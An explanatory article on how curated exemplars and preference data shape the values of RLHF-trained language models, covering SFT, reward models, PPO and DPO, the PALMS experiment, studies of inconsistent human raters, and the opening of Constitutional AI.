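# How curated examples and preference data shape the values of RLHF-trained models

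## How examples and preferences enter RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. Companies use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. They also use it, along with training on example answers, to give the assistant values such as fairness. A value here is a standard that guides what a model says or does, and experimenters infer it from the model's behaviour.

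Two kinds of data shape the model's values. An exemplar is a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Even a large dataset covers only a small fraction of the situations an assistant will meet, so it matters a great deal whether the model still acts on the values it learned when a situation looks different from those in the data.

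The classic RLHF pipeline is the one OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps after pretraining: training the model to imitate example answers, fitting a reward model to ranked answers, and using reinforcement learning to train the model against that reward model. Someone who wants to change a model's values can intervene at any of these steps.

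### Pretraining and imitation

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009. A model that had received further training after pretraining answered in two sentences.

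Pretraining also leaves open which of the many voices in the text the model will adopt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want the model to be able to recognize the misconception, but not to assert it half the time. They likewise want it to be able to recognize prejudice without expressing it.

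Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts to narrow this down. Developers train the pretrained model to imitate exemplars by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the exemplar's answer, and $D_{\text{SFT}}$ is the set of exemplars. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset, and the logarithm is natural. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the loss is a sum over tokens. A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 0.9 adds 0.11. As Lambert notes, this is the same loss used in pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt's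 tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers rather than to predict what users type.

The formula weights every token equally, including those that express the value being taught. If an exemplar declines to rank job applicants by sex, the few tokens that carry the refusal count the same as the greeting, the punctuation and the closing offer of help. SFT also has no rejected answers, so the model never gets a direct signal about what to avoid. For InstructGPT, SFT used about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by contractors.

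### The reward model

Preference pairs supply the missing contrast. Developers usually take the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the result to give chosen answers higher numbers than rejected ones. To connect the numbers with the choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise comparisons:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_c)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_c)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big).$$

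The left side is the predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives an answer the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$, which is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one.

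If a fair answer to a prompt about choosing between two tenants scores 1.2 and an unfair one scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The predicted probability that the fair answer is preferred is then $\sigma(0.8)$, about 0.69, and the loss is $-\log 0.69$, about 0.37. Further training on this pair would push the scores apart. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it, and a score of 1.2 does not by itself mean that an answer is fair.

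Now suppose the two answers are equally fair and the chosen one is 100 words longer. A toy reward model could have just two weights, $r = a \cdot \text{fairness} + b \cdot \text{length}$, with length in hundreds of words and both weights starting at zero. The fairness terms cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so this pair changes only $b$, whichever answer is labeled as chosen. The prediction begins at 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, and $b$ rises as the model trains on similar pairs. When $b$ reaches 0.8, the prediction is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37, the same as in the fairness example, so the loss can't distinguish the two reward models. But the toy model would now score an unfair answer of 400 words well above a fair one of 200.

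Real reward models have billions of weights rather than two, and their features do not separate as cleanly, but the same problem occurs. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports that a reward model trained on pairs meant to express helpfulness and harmlessness tended to give higher scores to longer answers in a test of 4,000 answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) found in three settings that gains in reward during RLHF came largely from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over SFT models. Replacing human judges with models does not solve this, because models such as GPT-4 also favour longer answers when they label pairs, as Lambert points out.

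Length is sometimes a valid cue. People often rate a thorough explanation above a short, vague one, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. Either way, the two answers in each pair of a fairness dataset should differ in fairness and in as little else as possible. A pair's value gap is how far its answers differ in the value they express. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that this gap is small in commonly used preference data.

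For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which limits how well any reward model can predict their preferences. Ouyang and colleagues described the model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to "human values" in general. InstructGPT did not significantly improve on GPT-3 on two benchmarks of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. One possible reason is that few customer prompts involved social bias, so few pairs contrasted a fairer answer with a less fair one.

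### Reinforcement learning and the leash

In the last step the model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels. Developers adjust the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

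The first term is the average score of the model's answers to prompts from the set $D$. The second penalises the model for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers that the model in training produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The usual algorithm for the maximisation is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes high-scoring answers more likely through a series of limited updates.

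The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the penalty keeps the model near its SFT starting point. With a smaller $\beta$, the model can move further from that point to increase its reward. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model can drift to kinds of answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only a handful of high-scoring replies.

The mathematics gives a feel for how much $\beta$ matters. The model that maximises the objective exactly is

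$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. So the odds of the fair answer against the unfair one are the SFT model's odds multiplied by $e^{0.8/\beta}$. Say the SFT model gives the unfair answer ten times as often as the fair one. With $\beta = 1$ the multiplier is 2.2, and the unfair answer still comes out about four and a half times as often. With $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is nearly 3,000, and the fair answer wins by about 300 to 1. That cuts both ways, because a small $\beta$ amplifies the reward model's weakness for long answers just as strongly as its taste for fair ones.

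Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for $\pi^*$ around so that it expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_c - \beta \log \rho_r\big)\big],$$

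with $D_{\text{pref}}$ for the set of preference pairs. The ratio $\rho_c = \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)$ compares how likely the chosen answer is now with how likely it was under the reference model, and $\rho_r$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The logarithm of the ratio, times $\beta$, plays the part of the score. Training starts from the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 0.5. DPO has no penalty term; $\beta$ does that work by fixing how far the model has to move before the loss counts a pair as settled. To reach a predicted preference of 0.69 with $\beta = 1$, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must grow 2.2-fold. With $\beta = 0.1$ they must grow nearly 3,000-fold, the same multipliers as before.

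Two features of DPO matter for values. First, it gives every pair a binary label, so a pair of answers that differ greatly in fairness gets the same label as a pair that barely differs. Second, the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. Lambert describes how the probabilities of both can fall during training, with the rejected answer's falling faster, which shifts probability to answers outside the dataset. SimPO, a variant, drops the reference model, divides each answer's log-probability by its length, and requires the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin. Researchers use "preference optimisation" to cover PPO with a reward model, DPO, SimPO and related methods.

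Few developers now stop after three steps. The open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million exemplars and a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. A value learned from early exemplars must therefore persist through a lot of later training to remain in the final model.

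### Three ways to measure a value

The most direct measure is the stance a model takes on a contested question. Bhatia and colleagues asked their models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with the classifier 92% of the time. A stance may not show the reason behind it. For example, one model may support quotas for women on company boards because it takes fairness to mean equal outcomes, while another opposes them because it thinks fairness requires identical treatment. A neutral label is also ambiguous, since it can mean either a balanced discussion or a refusal to engage.

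A second approach is to look for value words in the answer, such as "fairness", "equal treatment" or "respect", by counting them or by having a model tag the values that the answer expresses. This works on ordinary conversations, which may not involve a contested question. An earlier study of users' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, produced a list of 266 such values. But the value words in an answer may not match how it treats people. An answer can invoke fairness to the existing team while justifying the exclusion of an older applicant, or apply identical criteria to everyone without using the word "fairness". Simple counts also grow with length, so if preference training merely makes answers longer, the counts could wrongly suggest that the model's values have improved.

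The third measure is the action a model chooses when two values conflict. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) adopts the psychologist Milton Rokeach's view that values are standards for action and show most clearly under challenge. Each of its 11,188 scenarios offers two actions, each supported by a different value. A language model scores how well the chosen action fits a given value, and the average over scenarios runs from 0 to 1. This measure comes closest to conduct, and it reveals when a model praises fairness but chooses loyalty over it. However, it measures priority, so a model that puts honesty before fairness may still be very fair when honesty is not at stake. The two-way choice also rules out sensible first steps, such as asking for more information, and an action in a written scenario has no real consequences.

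### Five kinds of distribution shift

The losses above are averages over a dataset, so they constrain the model on prompts like those in the data but guarantee nothing on other prompts. A difference between training and test situations is a distribution shift, and a result that holds under one kind of shift may fail under another. For example, a developer might train a model on short chat questions about hiring, with chosen answers that judge applicants on merit and rejected answers that favour men.

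The easiest test changes the topic but keeps the form of the exchange. The developer asks how a landlord should choose between two families, one of them immigrants, and the model only has to extend the principle from jobs to housing.

To test a new format, the developer keeps the topic but changes the task, asking for a Python function that scores job applications and checking whether the code deducts points for a career break to raise children. This kind of transfer has some precedent, at least for following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data.

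After being trained on examples of telling a manager how to treat applicants fairly, the model is tested by having it run the recruitment inbox, where it can send invitations and rejections and nobody asks for its opinion on fairness. A model that would recommend inviting equally qualified men and women at the same rate might not do so itself.

A tester can also put pressure on the model by keeping the question the same and adding a push towards the wrong answer. In the hiring case, a manager might insist three times that clients prefer to deal with men. Liu and colleagues used a harsher version called the prefill. They inserted into the conversation a reply that violated the target value, as though the model had already given it, and added a bland follow-up from the user. They then measured how often a model that had answered well without the insertion still did so. In the hiring case, the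 inserted reply would already have removed the women from the shortlist.

A developer can test whether a value lasts through further training. For example, after training a model on fairness data, the developer might train it to write persuasive sales copy or solve programming problems, then repeat the original hiring questions word for word. If the answers have shifted back towards favouring men, the value did not last, even if the model did well right after the fairness training.

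One experiment can involve several of these shifts at once. For example, an agent managing a recruitment inbox has a new role, usually a new format, and perhaps pressure from a hiring target. If the agent fails the test, researchers can't tell from the failure alone which change caused it.

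## The PALMS experiment with eighty hand-written answers

A year before InstructGPT, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI showed that a tiny set of examples can change how a large model answers sensitive questions. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on eighty questions with hand-written answers. They used only supervised fine-tuning, with no preference pairs, reward model or reinforcement learning, so any change in the model came from imitating those answers.

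The eighty items came to about 120 kilobytes of text, roughly 0.00002% of the 570 gigabytes GPT-3 had trained on. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the blog post that announced the work, gives a percentage a hundred times lower, apparently because a percent sign was added to the fraction without converting it. The project began with a customer who wanted respectful answers from the model. Training a new GPT-3 for every such customer was not feasible, so the researchers looked for a small dataset that could adjust the existing model.

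### From written positions to written answers

PALMS has seven steps. Developers choose topics, describe the behaviour they want on each, write prompts, write answers, fine-tune the model, evaluate it, and return to an earlier step to fix what went wrong.

Solaiman and Dennison chose eight categories: abuse and violence, health, human characteristics and behaviour, injustice and inequality, political opinion, relationships, sexual activity, and terrorism. For each, they wrote a position statement of a sentence or two on what the model should support or oppose, with a short justification. For example, the model should oppose inequality and harmful stereotypes, especially against groups that international law protects, and it should not diagnose illnesses or prescribe treatment.

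Position statements are an early, very short form of what developers now call a constitution or model spec, a written statement of the values and conduct they want from a model. Anyone can read such a statement and object to it before training starts, which is hard to do with a set of examples. But statements this short leave many questions open, such as whether opposing inequality means a company should reserve board seats for women. The model also never saw the statements, so it could learn the positions only as far as the answers expressed them.

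Seventy of the eighty prompts covered broad subjects such as history, science, technology and government policy, including why San Francisco doesn't build more housing and how validation differs from cross-validation. The other ten targeted categories in which the model had done badly at first. The researchers chose the size of the dataset after trial runs with the largest model, in which punctuation, answer length and how often the model answered the question at all mostly stopped improving at around sixty examples. Those are measures of form, so eighty is not an estimate of how many examples it takes to teach a model a value.

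A professional writer produced the answers, which ran from 40 to 340 words. The style guide specified encyclopedic prose, with no first person, anecdotes or feelings. One of the two researchers had written an earlier batch herself, and the model trained on it gave poor answers that also seemed more biased. The researchers did not investigate why.

For the ten targeted prompts, the writer worked from outlines based on the position statements. One prompt was "What makes a person beautiful?" The position behind it opposes unhealthy beauty standards and treats attractiveness as subjective, and the outline repeated that people differ in what they find beautiful. The finished answer explains that standards of beauty vary between people, cultures and generations, and that some people look mainly at the face, others at personality, and others at body shape. Later researchers built a more elaborate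 pipeline for writing examples of ethical advice, but PALMS had already used outlines to turn principles into answers.

The writer did not always follow the outline. In one prompt, someone whose spouse has hit them asks how to cover the scar. The outline gave medical guidance, which was to refer the person to a licensed professional and not recommend essential oils. The answer mentions neither, and instead addresses the danger at home and gives the number of a domestic violence hotline. That is arguably a better answer, but it follows the position on abuse instead of the one on health, and the model trained only on the answer.

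The largest model went through the eighty items twice in batches of four, for a total of forty updates. In the loss, the researchers gave each question token a tenth of the weight of an answer token.

### What the control rules out

Solaiman and Dennison ran the experiment on GPT-3 at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. At each size they compared the base model with a "values-targeted" model, fine-tuned on the eighty answers, and a control model, fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. These passages were similar in length to the answers but not selected for any stance.

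The control matters because much of the internet text in GPT-3's pretraining is far less careful than an encyclopedia. Fine-tuning on any clean prose might make the model more polite, in which case the positions taken in the eighty answers would not explain the improvement. On toxicity, the control model scored between the base model and the values-targeted one, so good prose explains part of the improvement and something else in the answers explains the rest.

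The values expressed in the eighty answers may not be the only reason the values-targeted model was rated higher. The published control passages include a news item about bird's nest soup and an encyclopedia entry on apocrypha, and none of them answers a question. Only the values-targeted model got practice at answering questions briefly and to the point. For a base model that tends to wander off topic, that practice alone could have raised the ratings. A closer control would have used eighty answers in the same style with no particular stance. For future work, the researchers also suggest a comparison with a model trained on answers that express the opposite values.

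### What the raters found

For the human evaluation, the researchers wrote forty test questions, five per category, and sampled three answers to each from every model. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the relevant position, without knowing which model had produced it. These are the mean ratings for the two 175-billion-parameter models:

| Category | Base | Values-targeted | Gain |
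|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The average rating across the categories rose from 2.88 to 3.92. That is a large effect for forty updates, but the gain varied widely between categories. Each category's mean comes from fifteen answers to five questions, so a gain as small as 0.21 could easily depend on which questions the researchers wrote, even though they report a significant improvement in every category.

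Answers rated near 4 could also contain bad mistakes. In one test question, a child describes sexual abuse by a teacher. The base model defended the teacher. The values-targeted model recognised the abuse and listed adults who could help, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice. Solaiman and Dennison printed this answer because its score was close to the category average of 3.93.

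Another pair of answers shows that a value can be difficult to separate from a tone. Asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the base model opened with a joke, then condemned mass imprisonment as an injustice. The values-targeted model gave a sober account of slavery and inherited poverty but left out racism in the justice system. Its answer reads more like an encyclopedia, as the style guide required, but it is hard to argue that this answer opposes injustice more strongly than the base model's. The researchers found both answers misleading.

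They also ran the answers through the Perspective API, a tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The values-targeted models scored consistently lower than the base models. The researchers acknowledge that the tool flags harmless mentions of identity groups and is more likely to rate African American English as toxic. VentureBeat's *OpenAI claims to have mitigated bias and toxicity in GPT-3* adds that the tool struggles with text that quotes hate speech to condemn it. A model could therefore lower its score just by avoiding a subject.

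### Why larger models changed more

The largest models improved most on both measures. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, an open-source research group, told VentureBeat that the method seemed to work only above about 6 billion parameters. He took the results as further evidence that large models learn a lot from a few examples.

Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the model was extrapolating from pretraining text that already showed the desired behaviour. On this account, GPT-3's pretraining data contained many statements that beauty is subjective, and training on the eighty answers made the model more likely to write like those sources. A larger model has presumably learned more from such text and needs fewer examples to draw on the relevant part.

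Some of the widening gap in toxicity comes from the base models, which became more toxic as they grew. The largest one therefore had the most room for improvement. The researchers also suggest a scaling law in which the number of examples needed falls linearly as models grow exponentially. Their experiment can't establish this because they trained models of every size on the same eighty examples instead of varying the number at each size.

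The training did little harm to the model's other abilities. The largest model scored within one percentage point of its base model on 11 of 18 capability tests (the researchers count 12 in their summary). The biggest change was a drop of 2.1 points in six-digit addition. But 13 of the tests are arithmetic, so they would reveal little about whether the model had become worse at, say, writing in a style unlike an encyclopedia's.

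### How far the behaviour generalised

The researchers counted 34 of the 40 test questions as having no similar prompt in the training data, and they take the high ratings as a sign that the model was generalising. But the topics shifted only modestly. The test questions came from the same categories that guided the dataset, and the raters judged answers by the same positions that had guided the writer. The format also stayed the same, with one question, one answer and nobody arguing back.

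The largest gain came in a category with some of the closest matches between training and test questions. The training data included questions about what makes a person beautiful or likeable, and the test questions were who the most beautiful person is and how to make classmates like you. The base model's answer to the first test question described a healthy, wealthy old man with grandchildren. The values-targeted model's answer was that it depends on who you ask, followed by what some people believe, what others believe and what "still others" may believe, which is close to the structure of the training example on beauty. The last view it listed was that race or nationality matters most, which is odd after training against unhealthy beauty standards. This suggests that the model had learned the structure of the answer better than the judgment behind it.

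Similarity to the training questions can't fully explain the higher ratings. The political ratings rose by 1.20, though none of the five targeted items that the researchers published is about politics. But the seventy broad prompts included government policy, and OpenAI kept most of those seventy private, so outsiders can't check how closely they resembled the test questions.

A harder test changed the format. The researchers gave the models openings such as "She was very" or the name of a religious group followed by "are", sampled 800 continuations of each, and recorded the most common descriptive word. At 175 billion parameters, the words were:

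| Group | Base | Control | Values-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Mom | Lady | Lady |
| Men | Hero | Gentleman | Computer |
| Muslims | Brotherhood | Fastestgrowing | Heterosexual |
| Atheists | Theists | Minds | Distrusted |
| Black people | Combed | Sunglasses | Political |
| White people | Supremacist | Albino | Canadians |

Solaiman and Dennison see a broad move towards neutral words. For example, "Supremacist" disappeared, and at 13 billion parameters "Lady" replaced a slur for women. But "Distrusted" is hardly neutral for atheists, and the researchers themselves count "Heterosexual" and "Political" as new biases. The control model also lost "Supremacist", after training on passages with no chosen stance.

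Some of the smaller models' new top words were plainly worse. The top word for Muslims went from "Brotherhood" to "Terrorism" in the 125-million-parameter model, and from "Numberless" to "Isil" in the 760-million-parameter one. The measure is crude and no single change means much, because it keeps only one word from 800 continuations and ignores how often that word appeared. Still, if the eighty answers had given the models a general tendency to avoid stereotypes, new ones should have been rarer. The evidence that the training carried over to a new format is much weaker than the evidence from direct questions, and the researchers warn that the formats they tested may not represent other tasks.

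### One country's positions

The ratings measure agreement with positions that two people at a US company wrote. According to OpenAI, these positions drew largely on US and international human rights law and on Western movements for equality, such as the US civil rights movement. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) call the general approach beneficial but argue that the values and experience of everyone involved matter, from the engineers to the raters. Of the PALMS raters, 74% were white and 77% were between 25 and 44 years old. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that numerical scores can capture conflicts between values, where two different answers may each be right in a different culture.

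The positions and answers also reflect cultural assumptions. Under the health position, the model should not present certain treatments, including traditional herbal medicine, as scientific alternatives to medical care. The values-targeted model answered a question about when to propose marriage by discussing whether both partners feel ready. Solaiman and Dennison remark that such advice can impose Western beliefs about marriage on people with different customs.

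They had raised the general objection themselves. They reply that the positions serve as a template and were never meant to be universal. They chose a US perspective because it was the one they felt able to model, and another group could write its own positions and answers for far less than it costs to train a model from scratch. They argue that leaving a topic without a position would not make the model neutral, because lack of a position is still a position. They concede that one set of positions for a large population can marginalise minorities within it, and that writing separate datasets for many cultures would be difficult. Later projects approached the problem by asking members of the public to contribute principles.

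The reply is convincing about the procedure, but less so about the result. If eighty answers are enough because they steer GPT-3 towards text it was trained on, they should work best for outlooks that are common in that text, more than 93% of which was in English. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that the process may not work well for underrepresented cultures.

In separate tests of GPT-3, Johnson and colleagues found signs that training data can strongly influence a model's output. They asked the model to summarise texts from several countries, with three to five attempts at each. It summarised a section of Australia's firearms law as a warning about the loss of liberty, and a 2015 speech by Angela Merkel in favour of admitting refugees as a case for limiting immigration. If a model changes the values in a text it is given, eighty examples may not be enough to teach it an outlook that is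 rare in its training data. PALMS can't settle this, because Solaiman and Dennison tried only one set of positions, in US English.

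## Human raters and written principles as judges of fairness

The PALMS raters scored answers against position statements that two researchers had written. In ordinary RLHF, the raters' choices are the standard, which makes sense only if the raters have a stable view on the question. Since 2022, developers have also used a language model as the judge, giving it a written principle and asking which of two answers fits that principle better. Anyone can read the principle, but the result still depends on how the model interprets words like "fair" and "biased" in a particular case.

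### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings in RLHF data don't express a preference. They start from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers were only weakly related on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

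Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person assembles on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so different wording can change the answer. A third kind of bad rating, the measurement artifact, occurs when the rater misreads the task. The remaining ratings are genuine preferences, which should hold up when the same person sees the same item again or reworded.

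They tested this on two public datasets. In PRISM, people score a chatbot's answers on a 100-point scale. They found 136 pairs of near-identical prompts where the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. In just over half of these pairs, the chatbot's answers differed, so the person may have had a good reason to change the score. In 44 cases, the prompt, answer and model were the same, but the scores still differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

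The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a real but unsettled view. The cases included only inconsistent ratings, so the results don't mean that 57% of all RLHF labels are empty. The classification also relied partly on content, since a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. Questions about values mostly produced constructed preferences. For example, one person rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. A rater could reasonably see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

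In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so the researchers compared three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of the paired ratings, the two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a rewording of the same request. The rate varied by topic, from 24% for the reactor prompts to 5% for a pair about Goldman Sachs. With so few pairs, and only one researcher judging which were equivalent, it is hard to say how often this happens in general. The raters also judged individual requests, and comparing two answers may be easier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

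### What filtering changed

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, the researchers calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms rater. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, and divided that by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as they do across prompts picked at random.

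Raters with a ratio below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it. This is the gap between the two groups, though the paper's abstract describes it as the shift produced by filtering. If the groups are the same size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

Filtering out the inconsistent raters also changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and labeling the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. In an appendix, they report that, compared with draws from all raters, 17 prompts flipped when they drew only from the consistent half and 11 flipped when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Part of the effect may therefore come from changing the panel at all,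 and they give no figure for a randomly chosen half. A flip can also be a small change, since a prompt whose middle score moves from 48 to 52 gets the opposite label. Still, developers often collect only a few ratings per item, and they should worry if the label on nearly one prompt in five depends on which raters they keep.

I would expect the direction of the change to matter more than its size, if it holds up elsewhere.

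The less consistent raters were also more permissive, so their errors don't cancel out over many raters as random errors would. Including these raters makes the average verdict more lenient.

### Moral judgments that change between sessions

Both datasets were collected for other purposes. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, designed a study to follow the same people over time. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants made 60 such choices per session and completed up to five sessions within two weeks.

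Each session included the same six choices twice, with the patients and features in a new order each time. In two of these choices, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. In the two hardest, the features were split evenly between the patients. The researchers analysed the 404 people who finished at least three sessions, about a third of those who passed the attention checks. People who stay with a study that long may well be more careful than typical paid raters.

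Even so, they departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will answer the same way twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). For comparison, InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, on a different and probably easier task. Some of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals answering inconsistently.

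Keswani and colleagues also fitted a small statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the weights they gave to different features changed. They then split the participants at the median on how stable their answers were and on how stable their weights were. The 147 who were stable on both measures tended to rely more and more on the feature they cared about most. The 153 who were unstable on both used many features and changed the weights considerably between sessions. Another 55 gave unstable answers although their weights stayed much the same, and 49 gave stable answers although their weights changed.

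This directly affected training. The researchers trained a separate Bradley-Terry model with a neural scoring function for each person. The models' error rate on new choices was 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable in both ways than for the group stable in both. The unstable group's models also got worse as time passed after training in three of the four sessions tested.

Deciding which of a person's answers to use is harder. A participant who goes from using six features to two may be tired, which would make the early answers better, or may have worked out what matters, which would make the later ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

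### Noise or a minority view

Filtering preference data on moral questions decides whose judgment counts. If a developer repeats some items and drops raters who contradict themselves, a rater with an unusual but consistent view stays in. For example, this test keeps both raters who always object to quotas for women and raters who always support them. Dropping items on which raters disagree, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe as current practice, is worse in this respect because it removes the contested cases.

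The inconsistency ratio is a weaker test than repetition, because raters can score badly on it without contradicting themselves. For example, one PluriHarms prompt about student records asks how a school records grades, and another also asks for personal details, including names. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51. A rater who sees a large difference between them has more spread within the theme than one who finds everything about student records alarming. The ratio could therefore count careful distinctions as inconsistency, which might explain part of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

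Filtering on this ratio would probably not remove a particular demographic group, because age, income, education, politics and religion explained almost none of the variation among 97 raters. But it could still remove a minority view, and here it would cut the more permissive half of opinion.

Another reason for caution is that answers in the kidney study were less stable among people who weighed more features, and somewhat less stable among those who took longer to decide. The most consistent rater may therefore be the one with the simplest rule. In the hiring case, someone who thinks fairness means ignoring everything except sales figures will rarely change their answer. Someone who also considers that one applicant took two years off to raise children has more to balance, and may decide differently on different days. A strict consistency filter would keep the first rater and remove the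 second, who has arguably thought harder about fairness.

A sensible compromise is to remove raters who can't rate a greeting consistently, but keep the variation on contested questions as information. If a rater prefers one answer three times out of four, a reward model can learn a preference of 0.75, which is a score difference of 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry formula. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items to check consistency adds only $250 to a $5,000 annotation job, but they did not determine whether filtering or weighting raters improves the reward model trained on the resulting data.

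### Constitutional AI, first stage: writing exemplars

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic took a different route to consistent labels. They replaced all human labels for harmlessness with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution, but kept human labels for helpfulness.

The first stage produces example answers. It starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will usually go along with a harmful request. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, about a quarter of them written by people and the rest by a model. They then asked the same model to criticise each answer in light of a principle and rewrite it. They did this four times per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time.

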